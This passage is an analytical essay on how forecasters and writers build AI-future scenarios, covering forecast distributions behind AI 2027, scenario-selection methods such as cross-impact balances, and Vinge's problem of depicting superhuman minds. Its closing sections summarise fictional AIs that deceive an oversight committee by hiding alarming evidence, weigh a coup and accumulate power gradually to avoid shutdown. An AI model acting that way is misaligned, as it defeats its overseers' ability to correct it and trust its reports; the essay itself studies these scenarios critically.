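The two differ because such forecasts are usually lopsided. A project can finish only so early, but it can be delayed almost indefinitely. Harms argues that some events, such as a breakthrough in hardware, could speed AI up, but not by as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow it down.

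A common choice for lopsided quantities is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. Suppose the median wait for some kind of AI is 5 years, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, written σ, is 0.8. Then

mode = median × *e*^(−σ²) = 5 × *e*^(−0.64) ≈ 2.6 years.

So the most likely date is just over half as far away as the median date. There is only about a 21 percent chance that the AI will have arrived by the most likely date. The chance that it arrives during the third year, the most likely twelve-month period, is only about 14 percent.

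The gap can be this large in practice. Harms cites two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, whose curves for human-level AI peaked in 2027 or at its very end but had medians in 2031. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario with Lifland and others, had a median of 2028 at publication. Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026).

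In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called 2027 Kokotajlo's modal prediction, but he also suggested thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was about an 80 percent chance of things going more slowly. Both descriptions can be true, because the single most likely date can still have an 80 percent chance of being too early. In the lognormal example, the mode is 2.6 years, and the AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within 2.55 years.

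Kokotajlo himself may not have had those odds in mind. His median was only a year later, so 2027 was probably less extreme for him than for his colleagues. Alexander was speaking for the team, and its other members, including Alexander, had medians from the later 2020s to the early 2030s and expected automation to go more slowly.

AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared the team's old mode with the output of a newer model run on median inputs. In the lognormal example, the same mistake would turn 2.6 years into 5, and a reporter could announce a delay of more than two years when nobody had changed their forecast. The team's forecasts had also moved later, so part of the reported delay was real. The team admits that it was partly to blame for the confusion, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very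 prominently.

Readers who understood the difference still objected. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates, and points out that even Kokotajlo's forecast is broad. That forecast implied a 28 percent chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still. One reader asked in the comments why the story wasn't called "AI 2031", and said that choosing the most likely year felt a bit disingenuous. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that choosing the most likely year is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writers are open about the choice.

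That seems a reasonable test, and the mode in the lognormal example passes it at the 21st percentile. It would fail if σ were above about 1.04, because the more uncertain a forecaster is, the earlier the mode falls compared with the median. A very uncertain forecaster who always wrote about the most likely year would therefore write scenarios in which transformative AI arrives alarmingly early.

Another commenter on Ord's essay defended the early date by comparing it to planning a project. Someone may expect a project to take six months but, if asked to list the steps, come up with only four months of work. The other two months are for delays they can't name yet. The six-month figure is better for planning, but the four-month list is easier to follow and criticise.

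A story set in 2031 has the same difficulty. Its writer has to explain what happened in the extra years, and most explanations, such as a particular war or failed experiment, are individually unlikely. So a writer can set the story too early or include delays that probably won't happen. The early date makes the story easier to follow, but the critics in the same discussion feared that people would dismiss the whole warning if 2027 passed without the predicted events.

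Small underestimates also add up. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each takes one month with 50 percent probability, two months with 30 percent and six months with 20 percent. A story that gives each step its most likely duration, one month, finishes in ten months. The chance that all ten steps go that quickly is about 1 in 1,000, and the average total is 23 months. Harms compares the method of *AI 2027* to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take. In April 2025 he predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast.

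### Four rules for choosing a path

A writer who needs a single path can choose the most likely event at every step, take the median of each quantity, draw surprises at random, or decide the main outcomes first and fill in the details afterwards, but each method has its own drawbacks.

| Rule | Cost in realism | Criticism it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest event at every step | Too few surprises, and often too early a date | Real life never goes this smoothly |
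| Median of each quantity | Values may not fit together, and unlikely events still never happen | Nobody expects this combination |
| Random surprises | Roughly the right number of surprises, but almost always the wrong ones | That particular event is absurd |
| Main outcomes first | Details tend to serve the chosen outcomes | The writer chose the ending in advance |

Using medians corrects the bias towards early dates, so reality is as likely to be faster than the scenario as slower. But this only works for quantities, such as dates or spending. A war either happens in the story or doesn't, so a writer who includes only events that are more likely than not will leave out a war with a 30 percent chance of happening.

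Medians can also produce strange combinations. In a survey of AI researchers, the median forecasts for machines outperforming humans at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. AI Futures Project notes that setting every input in a model to its median does not necessarily produce the median result. Suppose an AI needs both a new training method and a new data centre, and each has an even chance of being ready by 2030. If the two are independent, the chance that both are ready by then is 25 percent, so the median date for the AI is later than 2030.

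Random sampling is the most direct way to get a typical path. The writer lists possible surprises with a probability for each, and rolls dice for every month of the story. In the 3 percent example, the story would have no surprises about 16 percent of the time, one 30 percent of the time, two 27 percent of the time, and four or more 11 percent of the time. A writer who didn't like the result would be tempted to roll again. The method also leaves out any surprise that nobody thought to list.

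The greater difficulty is probably how readers would react to unlikely events. Lifland told Filan that including more crazy events would have given critics more to attack, since each one would be very unlikely. If a scenario has an assassination in its second year, readers can't easily tell whether the writer expects it or got it from a dice roll. If the assassination changes everything that follows, the story may also become mostly about that. Writers could reduce the confusion by marking which events came from the dice, but this would make the story less pleasant to read.

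*AI 2027* comes closest to the rule of settling the main outcomes first. Lifland said the team tried to choose what they thought most likely for the most important matters, such as the date, whether the AIs share human goals and how involved the government gets. They then had to fill in many details they knew to be unlikely, including Agent-4's specific goals. He added that they never worked out exactly what they were optimising for, so the rule describes their practice only roughly.

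This approach avoids the worst effects of dividing events too finely, because the writer decides whether the AI shares its makers' goals before choosing among specific goals. But the conjunction rule also applies to the main outcomes. If there are three independent outcomes, each with a 60 percent chance, the chance of all three is about 22 percent. The details also leave the writer open to a different complaint. Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls the result "undeniably vivid", says its flourishes remind him of a thriller, and quotes a passage about a president who worries that the AIs may be flattering him before they betray him. Every detail in such a passage could be wrong without affecting the main argument, but the passage is what many readers will remember.

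For a scenario that aims at prediction, the best choice is probably to settle the main outcomes first and then add about as many random surprises as the writer expects. The writer would also need to publish a probability for each main outcome, so that readers could tell firm beliefs from details included only because the story needed something there. A single story written this way would still depend heavily on which surprises came up. If the writer rewrote the story with a new random set of surprises and the AI company still lost control of its AI, readers would have some reason to think that the loss of control didn't depend on one particular war or scandal.

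## How foresight methods choose a set of scenarios

A writer who can't settle on one path can write several, but must choose which. Even if the future of AI depended on only nine yes-or-no questions, there would be 512 (2⁹) combinations of answers, and few policymakers will read more than about five stories. Foresight practitioners have several procedures for narrowing the combinations to a small set. IZT's *Methoden der Zukunfts- und Szenarioanalyse* (2022), an overview from a futures institute in Berlin, sorts scenario techniques into those that extend trends, those that combine factors systematically and those that rely on creative storytelling. A team that wants a set of scenarios usually combines factors first and leaves most of the storytelling until the end.

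### Two axes, four stories

The simplest method, from the Shell tradition, is a two-by-two grid. Planners begin with a decision, such as whether a government should build its own AI data centres. They list the forces that could affect its outcome, then pick two that are very important and hard to predict. Each force becomes an axis with an extreme at either end, and crossing the axes produces four boxes. The planners write a story for each box and check how well their plan would do in all four.

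For the data centres, the axes might be how fast AI improves and how many companies control the best systems. The government might find that they would be valuable if two companies controlled AI, but a waste of money if cheap models ran on everyone's laptop.

The grid is easy to follow because readers can remember four futures as one picture. This has probably helped scenario planning spread. By 1982, more than half of the 500 highest-grossing American companies had adopted some form of scenario planning, according to Sustainability Methods' *Scenario Planning*.

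A two-axis grid is simple, but it leaves out every other factor. If nine yes-or-no factors matter, the grid fixes two of them, so each box still contains 2⁷, or 128, combinations of the other seven. The writer turns one of these combinations into a story. For example, the box for fast progress under one company's control includes futures where the AI shares its makers' goals and futures where it doesn't, but the story shows readers only one of these two possibilities.

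The axes also need to be roughly independent. Suppose planners consider fast and slow progress equally likely, but think that fast progress would leave one company in control 90 percent of the time and slow progress only 10 percent. Two of the boxes then have a 45 percent probability each and the other two 5 percent each, yet all four get a story of the same length.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) adds practical criticisms of the workshops where planners usually do this work. A workshop can cover only the factors it has time for, its results depend on the biases of the experts in the room, and planners cannot repeat it every time conditions change.

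### Four images of the future

Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, started from the many images of the future already found in politics, business and fiction, and concluded that they fall into four groups. In continued growth, the economy keeps expanding much as it does now. In collapse, society breaks down from war, disease or lack of resources. In discipline, people accept strict limits for the sake of an overriding value, such as survival or the environment. In transformation, technology or a change of beliefs produces a society that people today would hardly recognise.

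In Dator's method, each group receives a different one of these images and works out what its own subject, such as a school or a city, would be like in that world. Participants don't have to choose any axes, and they can't avoid a future because it is unpleasant or politically awkward. A company's planners would probably not think of collapse or discipline if the method didn't require it.

The AI scenarios fit Dator's images only loosely. *AI 2040* fits discipline for its first ten years, while governments hold back superintelligence. The race ending of *AI 2027* fits both transformation and collapse, because it transforms the Earth and ends human society. The images are useful for noticing that a set of scenarios has left out a whole kind of future, but they don't cover how any of those futures would come about.

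### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis can handle more than two factors. The analyst lists the factors and the states each could be in, writes out every combination, and removes those whose parts don't fit together. Nine yes-or-no factors produce 512 combinations, which would be tedious to check one at a time, so analysts usually compare the factors in pairs. There are 36 pairs of factors, each with four possible pairs of states, so the analyst makes 144 quick judgements. Ruling out one pair of states removes the 128 complete combinations that contain it.

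CFG, the think tank behind *The future of AI*, used this method. It began with 25 factors that could change important policy decisions and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. Four concern the technology: whether AI agents can do ordinary office work reliably, whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether anyone knows how to make a very capable AI share its developer's goals. The other five are whether America leads China by less than a year, whether the two governments are in an all-out AI race, whether one developer leads all the others by at least a year, whether powerful models are publicly available, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have agreed to binding limits.

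The CFG team set the remaining factors aside because it saw them as causes or consequences of these nine. Large job losses, for example, seemed to depend mostly on how well AI can work by itself. Public backlash seemed to matter mainly because it could stop companies building bigger models or push governments towards a treaty.

The team describes four of the rules it used to remove combinations:

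- There is no all-out race between America and China unless AI can greatly speed up AI research, because governments wouldn't otherwise treat AI as urgent enough.
- If AI can't speed up research in this way, there is no need for futures where its goals are a serious problem.
- One developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while America leads China by less than a year, unless there is an international agreement.
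- Powerful public models always lead to large-scale misuse.

These rules remove a little over half of the 512 combinations, leaving 210. The team then grouped those into about ten basic stories, a number it chose partly to avoid overwhelming readers. Most of this further narrowing depended on the team's sense of which futures were similar or important.

Even the stated rules involve more judgement than they seem to. A Chinese company a year ahead of everyone would technically satisfy both halves of the third rule, since America would then not be a year ahead of China. The rule therefore excludes a clear Chinese lead without an agreement, which is unlikely but not contradictory. The team justifies the fourth rule differently. It left out powerful public models that do no great harm because misuse is more relevant to policy, "not because it is unlikely".

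CFG had 20 experts from universities, civil society and government comment on the drafts, and excluded anyone with direct ties to industry. The group included Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the set of scenarios isn't fully independent of *AI 2027*. Their comments changed some of the stories. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, wary standoff was more likely, so the scenario now has an ending for each. The success of open Chinese models such as DeepSeek led the team to add an ending in which several countries have advanced AI.

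CFG arranges its final five scenarios along two dimensions: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits but remains useful. In "Big AI", a few companies sell capable agents and gain great power over everyone else. "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race" follow nearly the same course until 2027, then diverge. "Takeoff" describes an intelligence explosion.

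Two dimensions make a grid of four boxes, so at least two of the five scenarios must share a box. "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race" differ in how governments respond, which neither axis shows. The two dimensions are better understood as a way to help readers compare the scenarios than as the method that produced them. The grid is easy to read, but it doesn't show the full list of factors.

Dator's images provide a rough check on what the set covers. The set includes discipline in "Diplomacy", transformation in "Takeoff", something close to collapse in "Hot War", and growth in "Big AI", where AI agents drive the economy. CFG left out a business-as-usual scenario, arguing that even wider use of existing AI would change work and culture, but Wack's sets for Shell always had one.

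CFG also left out most day-to-day disruption and most effects on particular industries. It added some figures after writing the stories, to make them easier to compare, so the figures are not evidence for the stories. For example, the computing power used in the largest training run at first grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in "Plateau" and 3.5 a year in "Takeoff".

### Scoring how factors affect each other

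Morphological analysis treats a pair of states as either possible or impossible, but many influences are a matter of degree. For example, a race between governments makes it more likely that research will rely heavily on AI, but doesn't guarantee it. In 2006, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published a method called cross-impact balances, which gives each influence a score. Its main users are researchers on energy, climate and sustainability, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the website of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute that developed the method.

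In cross-impact balance analysis, the analyst first lists factors and their states, as in morphological analysis. For each state, the analyst judges how strongly it promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, typically on a scale from −3 to +3. According to Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, these judgements can come from published research, experts or experienced guesswork. To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores each state receives from the rest of the combination. The combination is self-consistent if every state in it scores at least as high as the other states of the same factor.

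Here is an example with three factors and invented scores. AI research is either automated or human-led, America and China are either in a race or bound by a treaty, and the public is either alarmed or calm. The table shows how much each state on the left promotes automated research, a race and public alarm. The scores for the opposite states (human-led research, a treaty and a calm public) are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

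| Influence of | On automated research | On a race | On public alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | – | +2 | +2 |
| Human-led research | – | −2 | −2 |
| Race | +2 | – | +1 |
| Treaty | −2 | – | −1 |
| Alarmed public | −1 | −1 | – |
| Calm public | +1 | +1 | – |

One combination is automated research, a race and an alarmed public. Automated research gets +2 from the race and −1 from public alarm, so it scores +1, and human-led research scores −1. The race gets +2 from automated research and −1 from public alarm, so it scores +1, and a treaty scores −1. Public alarm gets 2 + 1 = 3 from the other two states, and calm scores −3. Each state scores higher than its alternative, so the combination is self-consistent. The scores for all eight combinations are as follows.

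| Combination | Automated research | Race | Public alarm | States that lose to their alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, race, alarmed | +1 | +1 | +3 | None |
| Automated, race, calm | +3 | +3 | +3 | Calm |
| Automated, treaty, alarmed | −3 | +1 | +1 | Automated, treaty |
| Automated, treaty, calm | −1 | +3 | +1 | All three |
| Human-led, race, alarmed | +1 | −3 | −1 | All three |
| Human-led, race, calm | +3 | −1 | −1 | Human-led, race |
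| Human-led, treaty, alarmed | −3 | −3 | −3 | Alarmed |
| Human-led, treaty, calm | −1 | −1 | −3 | None |

Two of the eight combinations pass. In one, the race and the automation of research reinforce each other while the public worries. In the other, a treaty keeps humans doing the research and the public has little to worry about. The method doesn't show which is more likely, or how the world would get from one to the other.

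The result can depend on a single judgement. Suppose public alarm pushes governments towards a treaty more strongly, so that its influence on a race is −3 instead of −1. In the first combination, the race now scores 2 − 3 = −1, which is lower than the score for a treaty. Only the calm future with a treaty remains. The scores also suggest a possible path to that future, in which the alarm produces a treaty, the treaty returns research to humans, and the public then calms down.

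The combinations that cross-impact balances rejects are unstable, but they can still occur. In the month after the treaty, for example, research might still be automated and the public still alarmed. The most dramatic moments in a story, such as the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, are often unstable in this way. The method is therefore better at finding situations that could last than at finding the crises between them.

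*CIB Analysis*, a step-by-step guide to the method, gives a larger example: an imaginary country with six factors and 486 combinations, of which only 10 pass the test. One combination that fails has a government committed to prosperity, a dynamic economy, friendly foreign relations, social peace, rewards based on merit and an even distribution of wealth. Only the even distribution of wealth is inconsistent, because the other five states favour a different distribution. A writer could easily have put all six into a pleasant story without noticing the inconsistency.

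### Testing the climate panel's scenarios

The best-known test of an existing set by this method examined the greenhouse gas emissions scenarios published by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. Six modelling teams had developed these 40 scenarios from four storylines about population, the economy and technology. The panel called them all equally valid and gave no probabilities. Climate researchers then used the set widely, so any future missing from it was likely to be missing from their work too.

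In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) scored how the factors behind the storylines influence one another. They used the scores to rate the panel's scenarios for self-consistency, and also generated and ranked many other combinations of the factors. The four storylines differed widely in self-consistency, and the set had too few futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

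An earlier version of the study was part of Vanessa Schweizer's doctoral dissertation. In *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer writes that some futures with emissions possibly higher than any in the panel's set were perfectly self-consistent, and remained so when the scores changed. The scenarios with the lowest emissions were less consistent, but became much more consistent if global environmental policy had a stronger influence on the energy system. Schweizer recommended including energy and emissions policies as separate factors, because a low-emissions future is hard to explain without them.

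This is good evidence that a careful group of experts can overlook a coherent future, but weaker evidence about which future will happen, because the scores are judgements and a coherent combination can still be improbable. However, Schweizer points out that global emissions in the 2000s had been following the highest rates the panel considered.

Picking the most self-consistent combinations may produce several that are nearly the same. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict concluded from Schweizer and Kriegler's work that the method would be more useful together with techniques that keep a set diverse. One simple technique is to count how many factors differ between two combinations and keep combinations that differ on many. The two combinations that pass in the AI example differ on all three factors.

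### Plausible or probable

All these methods need a standard for which futures to include, and the usual one is plausibility. Abdelwahed and colleagues call a scenario plausible if it can happen, whether or not it is likely. The works they cite for this definition include a 2014 article by Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin, who defend using plausibility rather than probability as the standard.

There are good reasons not to assign probabilities to scenarios. No superintelligence treaty has ever been made, so planners can't use past cases to estimate how often such treaties succeed. And if planners label one scenario 60 percent likely and another 5 percent, managers may read only the first, which defeats the purpose of writing a set. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there, rather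 than about which was most probable.

Schweizer thinks the choice between the two standards is a false one. Forecasters who give probabilities have often been badly wrong. Long-term forecasts of American energy demand, for example, were on average almost 75 percent too high. But someone who has to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs some idea of how likely it is, and a set of "equally plausible" stories doesn't give them that.

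Readers who get no probabilities may also make up their own. Someone who gives each of CFG's five scenarios equal weight will put 40 percent on slower progress, because two of them, "Plateau" and "Big AI", describe it. If CFG had merged those two, the same reader would put 25 percent on slower progress. A team could avoid this by choosing its scenarios for plausibility and then publishing rough odds for the whole set, including the odds that none of them is close to what happens.

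Another objection to choosing scenarios by plausibility is that it favours familiar futures. People judge whether a story could happen by comparing it with what they know, so a set of scenarios that has to seem believable will tend to resemble the present. Schweizer thinks this has happened in energy research, where visions of the future "have too closely resembled the trends of today". The IPCC tried to prevent it by asking readers to view its storylines with an "open mind" and not to judge them narrowly by current conditions. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, and it sets no limit on how far a storyline can depart from the present.

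Sarma and colleagues suggest further tests. They would have planners concentrate on plausible futures that would have serious consequences and are hard to prepare for, particularly where nobody has prepared. They also warn against basing plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. They reason that plans made for a difficult future often work in an easier one. These tests give an unfamiliar scenario a better chance of inclusion, though somebody still has to judge it plausible.

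Whatever the standard, somebody's interests and values will influence the choice of scenarios. Selin argued in 2006, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that "in the end scenarios are always selective and political". CFG's set, for example, includes harmless public models only in scenarios where AI progress has stalled. A legislator deciding whether to ban the release of powerful models will find no scenario in which releasing them goes well, and may not know that the team left it out on purpose.

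In another example, the IPCC's full report described two fossil-intensive versions of one storyline, one relying heavily on coal and the other on unconventional oil and gas. The IPCC notes that these became a single group during the approval of its summary for policymakers. The change may have been meant only to make the set easier to follow, by reducing seven groups to six. But people who read only the summary saw one fossil-intensive version of the storyline instead of two.

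### Generating stories by computer

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances produce lists of conditions, and a writer still has to invent the events that lead to them. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi described in October 2026, searches for the events. An analyst supplies the starting situation, the possible events, what each event requires and changes, what each actor wants, and a maximum number of events. The program then looks for every kind of ending that a story within that limit can reach.

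A story has to pass four tests. It must obey the analyst's rules about what can be true at the same time, change something the organisation cares about, and end differently from what the organisation expects. It must also be plausible, which Abdelwahed and colleagues define as each actor having a motive for what it does and each event connecting to the rest of the story. The program keeps one story for each ending and doesn't rank the stories by probability, so familiar futures have no advantage in the search.

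They illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's oil scenarios. The possible events are that war breaks out, America resupplies its ally, the oil producers impose an embargo, the producers' alliance splits, and the American economy grows. With at most three events, there are 14 sequences, including the one in which nothing happens. The program keeps two. In one, war leads America to resupply its ally, and the producers respond with an embargo. In the other, the producers' alliance splits and the economy grows. The program rejects a story that stops after the resupply, because nothing in it has yet affected America's ability to buy oil.

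Abdelwahed and colleagues then tried the program on wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. Their model has 65 types of action, from public statements to military attacks. They took the starting situation mainly from a database of world news for the last week of 2020 and allowed five events per story.

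In the eight endings the program found, five of the 15 pairs go to war at some point. By the start of 2026, three of those five had exchanged attacks in reality: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not, and neither had Russia and the United States. The ten pairs that the program left at peace had all remained so.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the starting data already listed seven pairs as hostile or tense, including the three that went to war. Picking five of those seven at random would include all three wars 29 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent when picking five from all the pairs. The researchers also built the model after the wars had begun, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not as an independent test.

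The stories are less convincing than their endings. In one that leads to war with Russia, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, although the starting data list Iran as hostile to Ukraine. The story is consistent with every rule in the model, but few people who know the region would believe it.

The researchers got a similar result when they applied the program to shipping. Starting from January 2021, it found a future in which container ships avoid the Suez Canal, as many did from December 2023. In that scenario the ships avoid the canal because it is blocked, but the real cause was attacks on ships in the Red Sea. The set also did not include the stoppages at European factories that ran short of parts in January 2024, because in the model it takes more than five events to stop a factory.

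Allowing more events helps to some extent. In the war study, the number of endings rises from five with four events to eight with five events and 11 with seven. Only the longest stories include a future where Russia is at war with Ukraine while Iran is at war with the United States, as happened in June 2025. But longer searches take more time and memory, and no search can find an event that the analyst didn't put in the model. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk sent some of its cargo across Panama by train. The model had no railway, so in the program's scenario the ships went around South America instead.

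This is a more serious limitation for AI, because the analyst would have to list in advance everything a superintelligence might do.

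## Depicting minds smarter than the writer

In March 1966, *Analog* published Vernor Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", a story in which scientists have linked a chimpanzee's brain to a computer. The important sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment, never appeared. Vinge once tried to write a similar story, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

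Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego, recalled in his notes to a later collection, *True Names and Other Dangers*, that just by extending a trend in technology he had arrived at a mind he couldn't describe. He wrote that a clever man like Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and he thought writers facing a superhuman mind were in the dog's position.

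In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) turned this into a general claim about the future. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that existing models of the world would then stop working, a point he called the Singularity. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first because their job is to tell specific stories about what technology might do. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years in the future, but now they saw "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge said events beyond the Singularity were as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm".

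Unlike a novelist, the writer of a scenario about superintelligence can't avoid depicting minds smarter than their own by choosing another subject. *AI 2027* reaches Vinge's wall in the autumn of 2027, and its race ending continues for almost three more years.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Campbell's objection is that no character on the page can be much cleverer than its author. To show a character thinking, a writer has to supply the character's plans, arguments and discoveries, and a writer who could think of all of them would be just as clever as the character. Eliezer Yudkowsky has restated this as "Vinge's Law". The same reasoning applies to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because anyone who could predict all its moves could play equally well by making them.

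But a spectator doesn't need to be that good to predict who will win. Chess players have ratings, and a standard formula converts the difference *D* between two ratings into the stronger player's expected share of the points:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A chess player rated 400 points higher than her opponent can expect about 91 percent of the points, with a draw counting as half a point. A spectator can calculate this from the ratings without knowing the rules of chess. Predicting the moves is far harder. Someone who could guess each of the winner's moves correctly half the time would have about one chance in a trillion of guessing 40 in a row.

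A scenario writer can therefore argue that an AI far better than people at strategy will get its way, even if nobody can say how. This is a good reply to Vinge, but it relies on two things the spectator knows and the scenario writer doesn't.

Predicting a chess game from the players' ratings works only if both players want to win. A grandmaster playing against her six-year-old daughter may lose on purpose. Similarly, knowing how capable an AI is isn't enough to know what it will try to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 1998 that the values of whoever builds a superintelligence would be a good guide to what happens afterwards, unless the builders made a serious mistake. *AI 2027* assumes that they do make one, so it has to choose the AI's goals without that guide.

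The chess spectator also knows that both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts without her queen and rooks will probably lose to a good club player. An AI in a guarded data centre, run by people who can switch it off, might be at a similar disadvantage, or it might already have the resources it needs. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI could take over is about which of these is true, and measuring the AI's intelligence would not settle it.

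A writer who correctly predicts that an AI's intelligence would let it find some way to win still knows only how the story ends. Kokotajlo's team considered stopping at that prediction in *AI 2027*, but thought that much of the project's value would be lost. They were probably right, because the middle of the story contains most of what people could act on. For example, a head of security can't act on a prediction that the AI wins, but could do something about an AI that is in charge of checking its own code.

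Some of Vinge's early readers also thought he had exaggerated how completely superhuman intelligence would block our view of the future. The economist Robin Hanson replied in 1998 that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can and already know a good deal about minds in general. He expected our view to fade gradually, as it usually does. Bostrom added that if we could know nothing about that future, we would have no reason to try to steer it.

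These replies seem right about the general features of a superhuman mind. Vinge himself described some towards the end of his 1993 essay, writing that such minds would probably exchange information much faster than speech allows, and might copy and merge parts of themselves. He could infer this from what the minds are made of, without knowing what they would think. But a scenario needs events, and describing a mind's general features doesn't provide them.

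### How novelists get round the problem

Vinge took from Campbell's letter the advice to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. Wilmar Shiras wrote about superhuman children in *Children of the Atom*, and Campbell used a disguise in his story "The Idealists". Vinge also admired an episode of the television comedy *Quark* for finding another option, a senile superman. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the main characters were in suspended time when the rest of humanity vanished, and they never learn for certain what happened.

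A writer can also invent a reason why the superior mind doesn't exist. Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he liked writing about interstellar empires, but that these now seemed likely to come after the human era. "That's sad", he said, since neither he nor his readers were post-human. One way round this was a disaster that sends civilisation back to a lower level of technology. Another was to change the laws of nature. The galaxy in *A Fire Upon the Deep* is divided into Zones, which let Vinge set a limit on intelligence wherever the plot needed one. The limit applies to machines too, and it gets lower towards the centre of the galaxy.

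Vinge did something similar in a 2007 talk about the real future. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, but he devoted the talk to futures without it, because long-term planning made little sense otherwise. In one, programmers never learn to use the increasing power of their hardware, and by 2040 elderly nerds wander around old people's homes asking where the Singularity is. Focusing on such futures was reasonable for a talk on planning. But Vinge left out his main expectation because he couldn't describe it, so anyone who took the scenarios as a guide to what he expected would have been misled.

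Other writers show the brilliant character directly. Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters describes three ways to make a character seem cleverer than the author, all of them a kind of cheating. The first is to plant the solution. A prisoner might improvise an escape using a laundry cart, a guard's bad knee and a power cut, but the author put all three into earlier chapters for that purpose. The second is to choose the puzzles. A fictional detective solves every case partly because the author only gives her cases that the author can solve. The third is to decide that a good idea works. In real life, many clever plans fail for reasons nobody thought of, but a bluff at a fictional border crossing succeeds if the author wants it to.

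Yudkowsky thinks these tricks help only to a limited extent. He writes that "you cannot get something for nothing," so the author still has to do real work.

Speed of thought is the easiest advantage for a writer to give a character. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. If a writer spends 1,000 hours on a plan that the character thinks of in one minute, the character thinks 60,000 times faster than the writer. This is realistic as long as the character's mind is superior only in speed.

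Vinge called a mind that thinks faster than a human, but no better, weakly superhuman. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. For each minute the captors experienced, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan an escape. A strongly superhuman mind would also think better, and Vinge doubted that speed could make up the difference. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. In 1993 he wrote that most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind, although he thought the strong kind was the better guide to what would happen.

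### The same devices in AI scenarios

*AI 2027* largely expresses the AIs' superiority in units of human work, using a research speed multiplier. By September 2027 in the story, copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, so a year passes inside their organisation every week. By mid-2028, copies of Agent-5 average 200 times human speed, and a century has passed for them in six months. Readers can picture a year's work getting done each week even if they have no idea what the work is.

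AI 2027 treats the limits of speed carefully, with reasoning that a reader can dispute. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because the company still has to wait for experiments and each additional coder contributes less.

The multiplier is less suited to a mind that has better ideas. It measures how long researchers without AI would have needed to make the same progress, so it only works for discoveries they would have made eventually. The team says that the multiplier also covers new kinds of results, but its example is the change from game-playing AIs to large language models, which people made themselves.

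*AI 2027* conveys the quality of Agent-5's thinking by extending a scale of human ability beyond the best humans. In AI research, one copy of Agent-5 is twice as far above the best human genius as the genius is above a typical OpenBrain scientist. This gives readers a sense of the gap without describing any of Agent-5's ideas. Later, anyone who talks to Agent-5 quickly realises that it is "on a completely different level" and gives extremely compelling advice, but the story doesn't include any of that advice.

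Readers often see Agent-5 through the people it is deceiving. By September 2027, OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the research, and AI 2027 compares them to a board of directors who vote on the company's work without understanding most of it. In November, Agent-5 makes sure that the Oversight Committee of managers and officials sees impressive prototypes and no alarming evidence, and the committee is jubilant. Its members can't see how Agent-5 did this, so the writers don't have to explain very much.

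When the story does describe the AIs' thinking, they seem much more ordinary. Agent-5 considers an open coup, decides that people could still shut it down, and chooses to gain power slowly within the existing political system, as a cautious politician might. Agent-4 thinks of OpenBrain's rules the way a chief executive thinks of industry regulations. These comparisons make the AIs easy to understand, but a real superintelligence might not resemble an ambitious executive at all.

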